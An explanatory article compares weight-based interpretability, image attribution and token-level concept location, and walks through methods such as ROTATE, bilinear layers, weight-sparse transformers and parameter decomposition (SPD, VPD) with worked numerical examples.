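# Comparing interpretability methods based on weights, image attribution and token-level concept location

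## What do the three kinds of method examine, and what do they return?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. It is needed because developers design a training process, which then produces the network's mechanism. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand that mechanism.

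Weight-based methods examine the parameters a network learned in training. Image attribution methods mark the regions of an image that mattered for an output. Token-level concept location methods look for the words or image patches where a concept such as "water" shows up.

### Weights, activations and tokens

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly matrix multiplications. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

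Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, which process a sequence of units called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images in the vision transformer, which cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide and treats each of the N = HW/P² patches as a token. With 16-pixel patches, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra class token, which corresponds to no patch, goes in front of the sequence. Its final state feeds the part of the network that scores the possible labels. The smallest version in the paper, ViT-Base, has 12 layers, vectors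 of length 768 and 86 million weights.

Suppose that such a network receives a photograph of a duck on a lake and labels it "waterbird".

Between the patches and the label, each token has a running vector called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Two kinds of layer alternate, and each "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its result.

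Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector that the head reads at token j. The network computes Aᵢⱼ, the amount that token i draws from token j, afresh for every input. The product W_O W_V consists of weights alone, and it determines what the head carries across. If a head moves "redness" from a patch of apple to the class token, A supplies the route and W_O W_V supplies the redness. This split is what allows anyone to study a head without showing the network a picture.

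The other sort, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, processes each token separately. Its units are called neurons, and ViT-Base has 3,072 of them in each MLP layer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron's input weights as readers and its output weights as a writer. How well the input weights match the token's vector determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the neuron then adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to that activation.

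Attention mixes tokens, so a patch's vector comes to include information from other patches. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) multiplied the vectors of individual patches by the matrix that the network uses to score labels, and counted how often the correct class ranked first. In the last block of a model with 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of the patches that showed the object and 56.24% of those that showed only its surroundings. When they cut the attention between image patches, the rate over all patches fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. So a patch of lake may score high for "waterbird" by the last layer. The information may have come from the duck patches, or the network's template for the class may include typical surroundings; Vilas et al. leave both possibilities open. Either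 way, a high score at a lake patch deep in the network is weak evidence about the pixels in that patch.

### Features, concept vectors and superposition

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as redness or the presence of a beak. Sharkey and colleagues report that there is still no satisfying formal definition. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, which makes it hard to find features by examining neurons one at a time.

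Much current work therefore assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that distance along that direction corresponds to the concept's intensity. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. It seems to hold for many concepts, but the strong version, that it holds for all concepts, has failed in some models.

Directions also help to explain how a network can represent so many features. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap, as long as few of the features are active at once. The overlap causes interference, so a measurement along the "water" direction also picks up a little of any feature whose direction is close to it.

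A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to stand for a human concept. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, define the concept score of a token as the dot product of its activation z with the concept vector v for concept c:

s_c(z) = ⟨z, v_c⟩

A positive score means the token's vector points along the concept's direction. The scores can be used for concept detection, which means determining whether the photograph contains water, and for concept location, which means determining which patches contain it.

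### Three results for one photograph

Weight analysis can start without a photograph. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the vision transformer in CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared space. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the weight product of a single attention head into pairs of directions. The head reads one direction in each pair and writes the other, and a number gives the strength of the link between them. The method then describes each writing direction as a combination of a few concepts from a dictionary. For one direction in layer 21, the concepts were "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego" and "catalina island".

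A finding like this about the waterbird network would be a conditional that holds for every photograph: wherever the head attends to a token that matches its reading direction, it writes something shore-like. It would not show whether that happened for the duck. Gentile and colleagues point out that the head's actual contribution also depends on the attention scores and on how well the tokens match the reading direction.

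They obtained the description without using images, and Avrahamy and colleagues likewise split neurons in language models without running any text through them. To name the resulting pieces, however, they gave a language model examples of text that activated each piece. Working without a dataset is appealing partly because the choice of dataset cannot bias the result.

Other weight methods do use data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) breaks each weight matrix into simple pieces that, together with a remainder term, add up to the original, and uses text to learn which pieces the network needs for each input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a piece by a reading vector and a writing vector, which are the same for every input, and an importance function, which gives the tokens in a particular input at which the piece takes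 part.

An attribution method examines the photograph and one chosen output, here the score for "waterbird", and returns an attribution map, often called a heatmap, that assigns a number to every pixel or patch. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as distributing credit for a single prediction among the input features. Credit is measured against a baseline, such as a black image, a blurred copy of the photograph or an average over the dataset. If the network gives the duck a score of 9 and a black image a score of 2, many methods divide the difference of 7 among the 196 patches. A different baseline changes the total to be divided, and often each patch's share of it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they warn against reading most maps as causal effects.

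The map also has no verbal description of what the network responded to. Bright patches along the waterline could mean that it responded to the colour of the lake, the texture of ripples or the duck's reflection.

Concept location shows which parts of an image match a named concept. An analyst collects examples with and without water, finds a direction that separates their activations, and scores each patch of the photograph by its dot product with that direction. This returns a set of patches for "water", and the same process returns a much smaller set for "beak". Unsupervised extraction can find the directions without labels, but someone still has to identify the one for "water". The dot product doesn't include the network's "waterbird" score, so the map of "water" could be perfect even if the network chose its label on other grounds.

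| Family | What it examines | Needs data? | Needs labelled concepts? | What it returns | One input or all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights | No for direct reading; yes for learned decompositions | No, though naming the parts takes a dictionary or a describer | Statements about the network, such as "this head writes a shore direction" | All inputs; learned decompositions add importance values for each input |
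| Attribution map | How one output depends on parts of the input | The photograph and a baseline | No | A score for each pixel or patch | One input |
| Concept location | The activations at each token | Yes, to find the concept vector | Usually; unsupervised directions need names afterwards | The patches where "water" or "beak" is present | One input, with a concept vector that stays the same for all |

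The last column separates local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which concern the network's behaviour in general. Sharkey and colleagues trace local attribution to the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", and work on mechanisms to the question of how the model solved a whole class of problems. Answering one question may not answer the other. Even with a complete list of what every head can write, we would not know why this duck got its label. Heatmaps for ten thousand ducks would also not explain the computation that they share.

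### Methods that borrow from more than one family

Sparse autoencoders are probably the best-known method that doesn't fit in a single row. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network trained to reconstruct another network's activations, using only a few features at a time from a very large set. Each feature has a direction. If a feature responds to water, its direction is in effect a concept vector that analysts can use to score patches, without anyone having labeled the concept in advance. The set of directions is the same for all inputs, as in weight analysis, but it comes from activations and depends on the data that produced them.

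A transcoder has a similar design, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input so that it can stand in for the layer's computation. A cross-layer transcoder writes its predictions to several later layers. Modelling computation in this way comes closer to the aim of weight analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the substitute has a different mathematical form from the original network, which makes it hard to connect its parts with the parameters that perform the computation. Sharkey and colleagues make a related complaint about the whole group of methods, that they decompose the activations before and after a mechanism but not the mechanism itself. The two papers share authors who develop parameter decomposition as the alternative, so they are hardly neutral, but the distinction between decomposing activations and decomposing mechanisms seems right.

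Circuit methods look for the internal parts that produced a behaviour and for the connections between them. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that they rely on the same techniques as heatmap methods: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. For example, a researcher can cover part of an image of a duck with a grey square and measure how the model's score changes, or disturb an attention head and measure the change in the same score. Disturbing the model's components in this way produces a kind of heatmap over them.

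### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. A heatmap that highlights the duck is plausible, but if the network relied on the lake, the heatmap is unfaithful. A faithful one would highlight the lake, even if that looked odd. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that rely on context in this way, recognising fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Waterbirds, a test set of birds on backgrounds from the wrong habitat, is designed to expose this kind of reliance.

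Gentile and colleagues measured plausibility and fidelity separately and found that a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. For plausibility, they asked a language model to rate the coherence of the concepts assigned to a direction from 1 to 5. For fidelity, they rebuilt the direction from those concepts and computed its cosine similarity to the original. Picking the concepts most similar to the direction gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, and adding more concepts barely improved them. A standard algorithm that picks concepts only to reduce reconstruction error gave better reconstructions but less coherent lists. Their own algorithm also rewards coherence. Its results fall between those of the other two, and a setting adjusts the balance between plausibility and fidelity.

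Even with 50 concepts per direction, none of the three procedures rebuilt every direction perfectly. Yet the model's image classification accuracy hardly dropped when the researchers replaced the directions in the last layer with the reconstructed versions. An explanation can therefore miss part of what a weight matrix contains and still preserve the model's behaviour on a given test, so calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what it is faithful to.

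## What can be read directly from a network's weights?

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers with no labels on its rows or columns. To read one, an analyst multiplies it by something whose meaning is already known, such as a language model's word vectors, the pixels of an image, or previously identified features. Direct methods differ in where they get these labels and how they handle the network's steps that are not matrix multiplication.

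### Attention heads

Besides W_O and W_V, an attention head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which determine where it attends. Elhage and colleagues study these two as a product as well, because the network only ever uses them together. The score with which token i attends to token j is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √d

where d is the width of the head. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives the attention amounts Aᵢⱼ.

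In a language model, every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector with which it enters the network, and an unembedding, the vector that scores it as a possible next token. If a model has a single attention layer and no MLP layers, and we ignore position and normalisation, each attention head works directly on the embeddings. An analyst can then compute two tables for each head without running the model. Multiplying W_Qᵀ W_K by the embeddings on both sides gives a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. Multiplying W_O W_V by the embeddings on one side and the unembeddings on the other gives a table of how much attending to one token raises the score of another as the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model as a combination of bigrams, where the current token alone predicts the next, and skip-trigrams of the form "A … B C", where an earlier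 token A and the current token B together predict C.

The tables can also reveal mistakes that the head's design makes unavoidable. Suppose a head attends from both "hot" and "cold" to an earlier "drink", and this makes "tea" and "beer" more likely to come next. The current token affects how strongly the head attends to "drink", but not which tokens that attention makes more likely. So if the head makes "cold beer" more likely, it must also make "hot beer" more likely.

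Even in this small model, though, the tables alone don't determine how the head behaves on a given text. Softmax divides by a total over the whole sequence, so the same score can produce very different amounts of attention. If "drink" scores 2 and the only other token scores 0, "drink" receives 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 4 reduces the share for "drink" to 12%.

In a deeper network, a head receives the residual stream, which is the sum of the embeddings and everything that earlier layers have added. Because it is a sum, an analyst can still multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix. The product, called a "virtual weight", describes the direct path between the two layers but leaves out whatever the layers in between do with the same signal.

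### Neurons and the vocabulary

Multiplying an MLP neuron's output weights w by the unembedding matrix U in the same way gives z = wU, a vector with one number per vocabulary token. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. For a polysemantic neuron, the list of tokens mixes several topics, and Avrahamy and colleagues built a method called ROTATE to separate them.

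ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron gave 10 tokens out of 10,000 a score of 1 and all the others 0, the kurtosis would be about 1,000. Avrahamy and colleagues suspected that high kurtosis is associated with a single clear concept, and tested this on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to particular concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in the language model Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

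For each neuron, ROTATE looks for a vector v that stays close to w but has a higher kurtosis, by minimising

−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where λ sets how much kurtosis counts. The cosine term matters because plenty of directions have high kurtosis and no connection with the neuron. Each v is a reflected copy of w, so it keeps the same length. Repeated searches tend to end at the same v, so after each round the method masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results "vocabulary channels".

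Describing the channels and testing them against the neuron's behaviour took two million tokens of text. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching ones. In two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of features taken from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% of random channels. The comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoder features, which were trained to describe the residual stream rather than single neurons.

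Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels one at a time. Removing a channel from a neuron's output weights cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90% when the model put the vector into words. Removing a different channel raised the frequency slightly on average, though the results varied widely. On the input side, removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing other channels left it almost unchanged. Some of that drop is expected because the researchers chose the channel for its match with the input. The small effect of removing other channels is better evidence that the channels are separate.

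ROTATE's clearest advantage over activation-based work appeared when its channel descriptions were merged into one description per neuron. Usually, a language model reads the texts that activate a neuron most and describes what they have in common. A language-model judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions to the strongest descriptions of this kind in 63% to 69% of comparisons on moderately activating inputs (ranked 100th to 500th). Against a simpler baseline that combined top-activating text with the vocabulary projection, ROTATE roughly tied on the top 100 inputs and did better on lower-ranked ones. This makes sense because a description based on a neuron's most extreme responses may not cover its ordinary ones.

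The projection works best in layers whose vectors line up with the vocabulary, and Avrahamy and colleagues chose their layers accordingly. A vision transformer has no vocabulary, so Gentile and colleagues needed a dictionary of concepts for CLIP.

### Layers that reduce to sums of squares

ROTATE describes what a neuron's weight vectors contain, but not how the layer combines its inputs. The activation function makes this hard to read from the weights. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. In a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the weight on x₁ is 1, but raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 1 and changes nothing when x₂ is 0. The effect of x₁ depends on the rest of the input, so it can't be determined from the weight alone.

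Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the problem by using a layer without an activation function. A bilinear layer computes two linear maps of its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. For one unit with weight vectors w and v, the output is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀQx

where Q is a symmetric matrix built from w and v. An expression of the form xᵀQx is known as a quadratic form, and linear algebra offers an exact way to take it apart: find the eigenvectors of Q, the directions that Q stretches without turning. If vᵢ are the eigenvectors, with length 1, and λᵢ the amounts of stretching, or eigenvalues, the output equals Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

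The smallest interesting case is a unit that outputs x₁x₂. Here w is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), and Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. Substituting them gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, that is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, it is 2.25 − 2.25 = 0. When only one input is nonzero, the two squares are equal and cancel, so the unit works as a soft version of "both x₁ and x₂".

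Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One feature became active after negations such as "not" and raised positive words such as "good" when the sentiment so far was negative. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors about equally, while adding a negation activated the positive one more than the negative one. Values computed from those two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example. In a wider check across three language models, though, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only the inputs on which the feature was active.

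The image results are easier to inspect because first-layer eigenvectors can be mapped back to pixels. In a network trained on handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading eigenvectors highlighted the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two highlighted the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In networks trained without protection against overfitting, eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, and an analyst could see this fault without any test images.

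Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer, an existing interpretability challenge that had asked researchers to work out the hidden rule behind an image classifier's labels. The classifier labeled an image "true" if it resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered the rule from one eigenvector. The eigenvector's response to an image is squared, so a match and an inverted match both give a high value. They could not apply the method to the challenge's original network, which used a different architecture.

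That restriction is the main drawback. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform almost as well as the layers in common use, but the network has to be trained with them from the start. Deeper layers also need labels for their outputs, and these came from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis of those layers depends on data again. Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to one another, while a network's concepts may not be.

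### Feature descriptions without a corpus

For ordinary networks, a transcoder can supply the labels. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The dot product of an earlier feature's decoder vector with a later feature's encoder vector gives the strength of their connection, which is the same for every input. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) turned these strengths into written descriptions with a method called WeightLens.

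WeightLens compares a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token and with the decoder vectors of all earlier features. It keeps only extreme outliers, and adds the tokens that describe the earlier features to which the feature is strongly connected. It then runs each candidate token through the network and drops those that don't activate the feature. The method needs no corpus or second language model, but it does require running the network.

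WeightLens produced validated descriptions for only 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the Gemma descriptions with ones based on strongly activating text, the WeightLens descriptions generally did better on clarity (whether a language model could use them to write texts that activated the feature) and responsiveness (whether the feature responded more to such texts than to random ones). Activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether the feature responds only to inputs that fit the description. A correct list of tokens can still leave out context that the feature requires.

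One feature in layer 12 of Gemma depends heavily on context. It activates on things that the text has already mentioned, or that words such as "this" or "former" mark as definite, so no list of tokens describes it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found this pattern by tracing, on real text, which earlier tokens contributed to the feature through attention heads. Where WeightLens failed, activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor, so those features may just be hard to describe. The connections in question also belong partly to the transcoder, so Bushnaq and colleagues' complaint about substitutes applies to them.

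### Networks trained to have few weights

A more drastic option is to train a network that is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the paper looked for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

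The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Deleting the few parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on them.

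Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. The team made a preliminary attempt to link a sparse model to a dense one with learned maps between their activations. Another possibility is to rewrite each matrix of a trained dense network as a product of two sparse matrices, which avoids training a new network from scratch.

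Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a recognisable role. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to describe those places, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They scored each description by restoring the weight only at the places it picked out and measuring the share of the damage to the model's loss that disappeared, which they call the recovery. The inverse is the share that disappears when they restore the weight everywhere else instead. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and applies to no more than half of all positions. The last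 condition rules out descriptions that succeed by covering nearly every position.

| Model | Same text as the description | New text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

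The percentages refer to nonzero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the table's columns, so it is safer to rely on the table. In the strictest column, the rates for the two dense models are near zero. The gap between sparse and dense models is more dependable than any single rate. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

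The rates also depend on what the descriptions can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could examine only the current token, and 0.83 when it could look back eight tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a successful description specifies when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their results are evidence that single weights can be meaningful units, but the method does not read weights directly, because it requires running the model on text many times.

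### Large weights that do nothing

Superposition explains much of why the weights of dense networks are hard to read. When features overlap, a connection between two of them can be a by-product of a connection between two others. Suppose the directions for "apple" and "contract" have a cosine similarity of 0.4 because the network has too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal. A later unit that detects legal clauses reads the "contract" direction with a strength of 5. It also reads a "signature" direction, orthogonal to the other two, with a strength of 1, since signatures are weak evidence for a clause. Its weight from "apple" is then 5 × 0.4 = 2, twice its weight from "signature", although apples have nothing to do with legal clauses.

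If the unit then subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU, a contract alone gives 5 − 3 = 2, while an apple alone gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The weight from "apple" therefore has no effect unless a contract also appears, and if the two hardly ever appear together, training does little to remove it. Ranking connections by size would still place "apple" above "signature".

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such by-products as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general. Their team at Anthropic had been working on attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. These graphs trace how features contributed to the output for a single prompt, where most features are inactive and so most of the spurious connections drop out.

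Averaging contributions over a dataset is one way to get from single prompts to a general description of the network. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite earlier work in which the averages often differed greatly from the raw connection strengths, and so depended on the choice of dataset. WeightLens instead uses a threshold for outliers and a check that runs the model, but the threshold alone would not catch a large interference weight. A similar difficulty would arise without superposition, because a weight matrix doesn't record which inputs occur or how often. Raw weights between concepts in a vision transformer have also turned out to be poor predictors of importance.

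### Inputs that nobody has tried

Pearce and colleagues defend analysing weights despite these problems, even though activations are much easier to collect. They argue that explanations fitted to a dataset may fail outside it, whereas a decomposition of the weights holds for any input the layer could receive. They suggest that measuring how much of a layer's weights an explanation leaves out could plausibly be used to prove limits on the layer's output. That is still a proposal, but they did use the eigenvectors of their digit classifier to construct patterns that caused misclassifications when added to an image. They constructed these patterns without using any images or running the network, and the patterns lowered accuracy more than scrambled versions did.

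Gao and colleagues describe a sparse model that has to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Because an average is a poor way to count, the researchers could predict how the circuit would fail. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list should raise the average, and a very long list should dilute it. As predicted, the comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists received only one. Dense models of similar ability were vulnerable in the same way.

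This is good evidence that a mechanism can support predictions about unfamiliar inputs, but Gao and colleagues found the mechanism by pruning the network using examples of a known task, rather than by reading weights alone. The six main channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers think tracing these connections without task data would be difficult.

Which weights count as noise also depends on whether the analyst cares about unfamiliar inputs. For everyday text, an analyst can ignore the connection from "apple" to the legal clause detector. But a contract for the sale of apples would raise the detector's output from 2 to 4, so that weight matters to someone searching for inputs that make the model fail.

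## Can the weights be split into parts that each do one job?

A network's architecture divides it into individual weights, neurons and attention heads, but these units may not each do one job. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and several heads may share one task. Parameter decomposition looks for better units by writing the weights as a sum of parts and training the parts until each input needs only a few of them.

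### Weight matrices as sums

The parts are usually rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, and it turns an input x into u(v·x). It therefore has one reading direction, v, and one writing direction, u. Parameter decomposition expresses a weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

where each product is a subcomponent, C is the number of subcomponents, and Δ is the remainder that they fail to capture.

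Singular value decomposition, which Gentile and colleagues applied to attention heads, also produces a sum of this kind. Its directions must be at right angles, so it can't produce more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition can produce more parts, which is necessary if the network stores features in superposition.

A matrix can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, so most of the method is criteria for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements in their version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). The parts must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible for each input. Removing any combination of the parts it doesn't need for an input should leave the output unchanged. Each part should also be simple, since otherwise the whole network would qualify as a single part.

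### Which parts does an input need?

The second and third requirements depend on causal importance, a number assigned to each subcomponent at each token. An importance of 0 means an analyst can remove the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, without changing the network's output. An importance of 1 means removing it would change the output.

Suppose that one subcomponent of the earlier legal-clause detector reads the "contract" direction. In a text about apples, interference makes this subcomponent contribute 2. That is below the detector's threshold of 3, so the output is 0 with or without it, and its importance is 0. In a text about a contract, removing it would lower the output from 2 to 0, so its importance is 1. The explanation therefore omits the large interference weight from "apple" wherever that weight has no effect.

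Measuring each subcomponent's importance directly would take far too many runs, so a second neural network learns to predict it. In VPD, this causal importance function is a transformer that is wider than the network under study and receives the activations entering every weight matrix. Identifying which subcomponents matter for a given text therefore depends on this second network.

Training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

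m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is its predicted importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 for every r, and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. With the masked parts in place of its own weights, the network should make almost the same predictions as before, whatever the values of r.

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed. Setting every mask to g, which removes all the unneeded parts at once, would be an easier test, but it can miss parts that cancel each other. Suppose a network gives a photograph a "waterbird" score of 5, with part A adding 4 and part B subtracting 4. Removing both leaves the score at 5, so the easier test would accept both as unneeded. But removing only A lowers the score to 1, and removing only B raises it to 9, so both count as needed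 under the stricter requirement.

The easier test, which activates only the parts an input needs, would also accept a decomposition that explains nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing one part for each training input, built to reproduce the network's output on that input and marked as unneeded on all others. The match would be perfect, but the parts would amount to a lookup table. The stricter test rejects this decomposition because activating parts that belong to other inputs would ruin the output. Explanations that pass the stricter test can also be combined. If one set of parts accounts for the first input and another set for the second, the two sets together should work for both.

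### From APD to VPD

Nobody can try every combination of masks, so the three main versions of parameter decomposition approximate the ideal in different ways. The first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list its problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each part was a full set of weights, so it took as much memory as the whole network. The user had to choose in advance how many parts an input would need, and the method recovered known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. It also estimated importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

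Their own method, SPD, came out in June 2025 and introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the learned importance values and the masks. It draws each r at random, so every combination has some chance of being checked. Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that stored features in superposition and others that spread a computation over several layers. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two that had been too hard for APD.

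Random masks were too weak a test for language models, possibly because damaging combinations are so rare that random draws seldom hit them. VPD, published in May 2026, therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the masked network's predictions as bad as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, they could then find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

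VPD's training loss has five terms, with these coefficients in the main experiment:

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_remainder

The first two measure how much the masked network's predictions differ from the original's under adversarial and random masks. L_importance sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and averages over tokens, which pushes importance values towards zero. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the sum gets closer to a count of the needed subcomponents. L_remainder keeps Δ small. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the masks can remove it too.

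Bushnaq and colleagues include L_frequency because even a rank-one matrix can combine two jobs. They saw signs of subcomponents that took part in one computation when the input matched the reading direction and an unrelated one when it pointed the opposite way. L_importance doesn't encourage separating these jobs, because its penalty is the same for one part needed at 1,000 tokens as for two parts needed at 500 tokens each. L_frequency multiplies each part's total importance s by log₂(1 + s). Before averaging, the penalty is then about 9,970 for the single part and 8,970 for the two parts together, which favors splitting them. The researchers say they are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

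### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, which make up more than half of the parameters, and decomposed the other 24 matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token, or between eight and nine per matrix, which is far fewer than the up to 768 independent directions a full matrix in this model can have.

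To check how much of the model those parts captured, the researchers measured its loss on new text under several kinds of mask. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of the original training run the model had needed to reach that loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
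| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% shows that the subcomponents add up to something close to the original weights, but that test keeps all of them active, so it doesn't check the importance values. Using only the subcomponents with importance above 0 gives a loss of 2.94. The original model had already reached that loss after about an eighth of its training, so the gap from 2.71 matters more than its size suggests. Random masks do better, presumably because they leave about half of each unneeded subcomponent in place.

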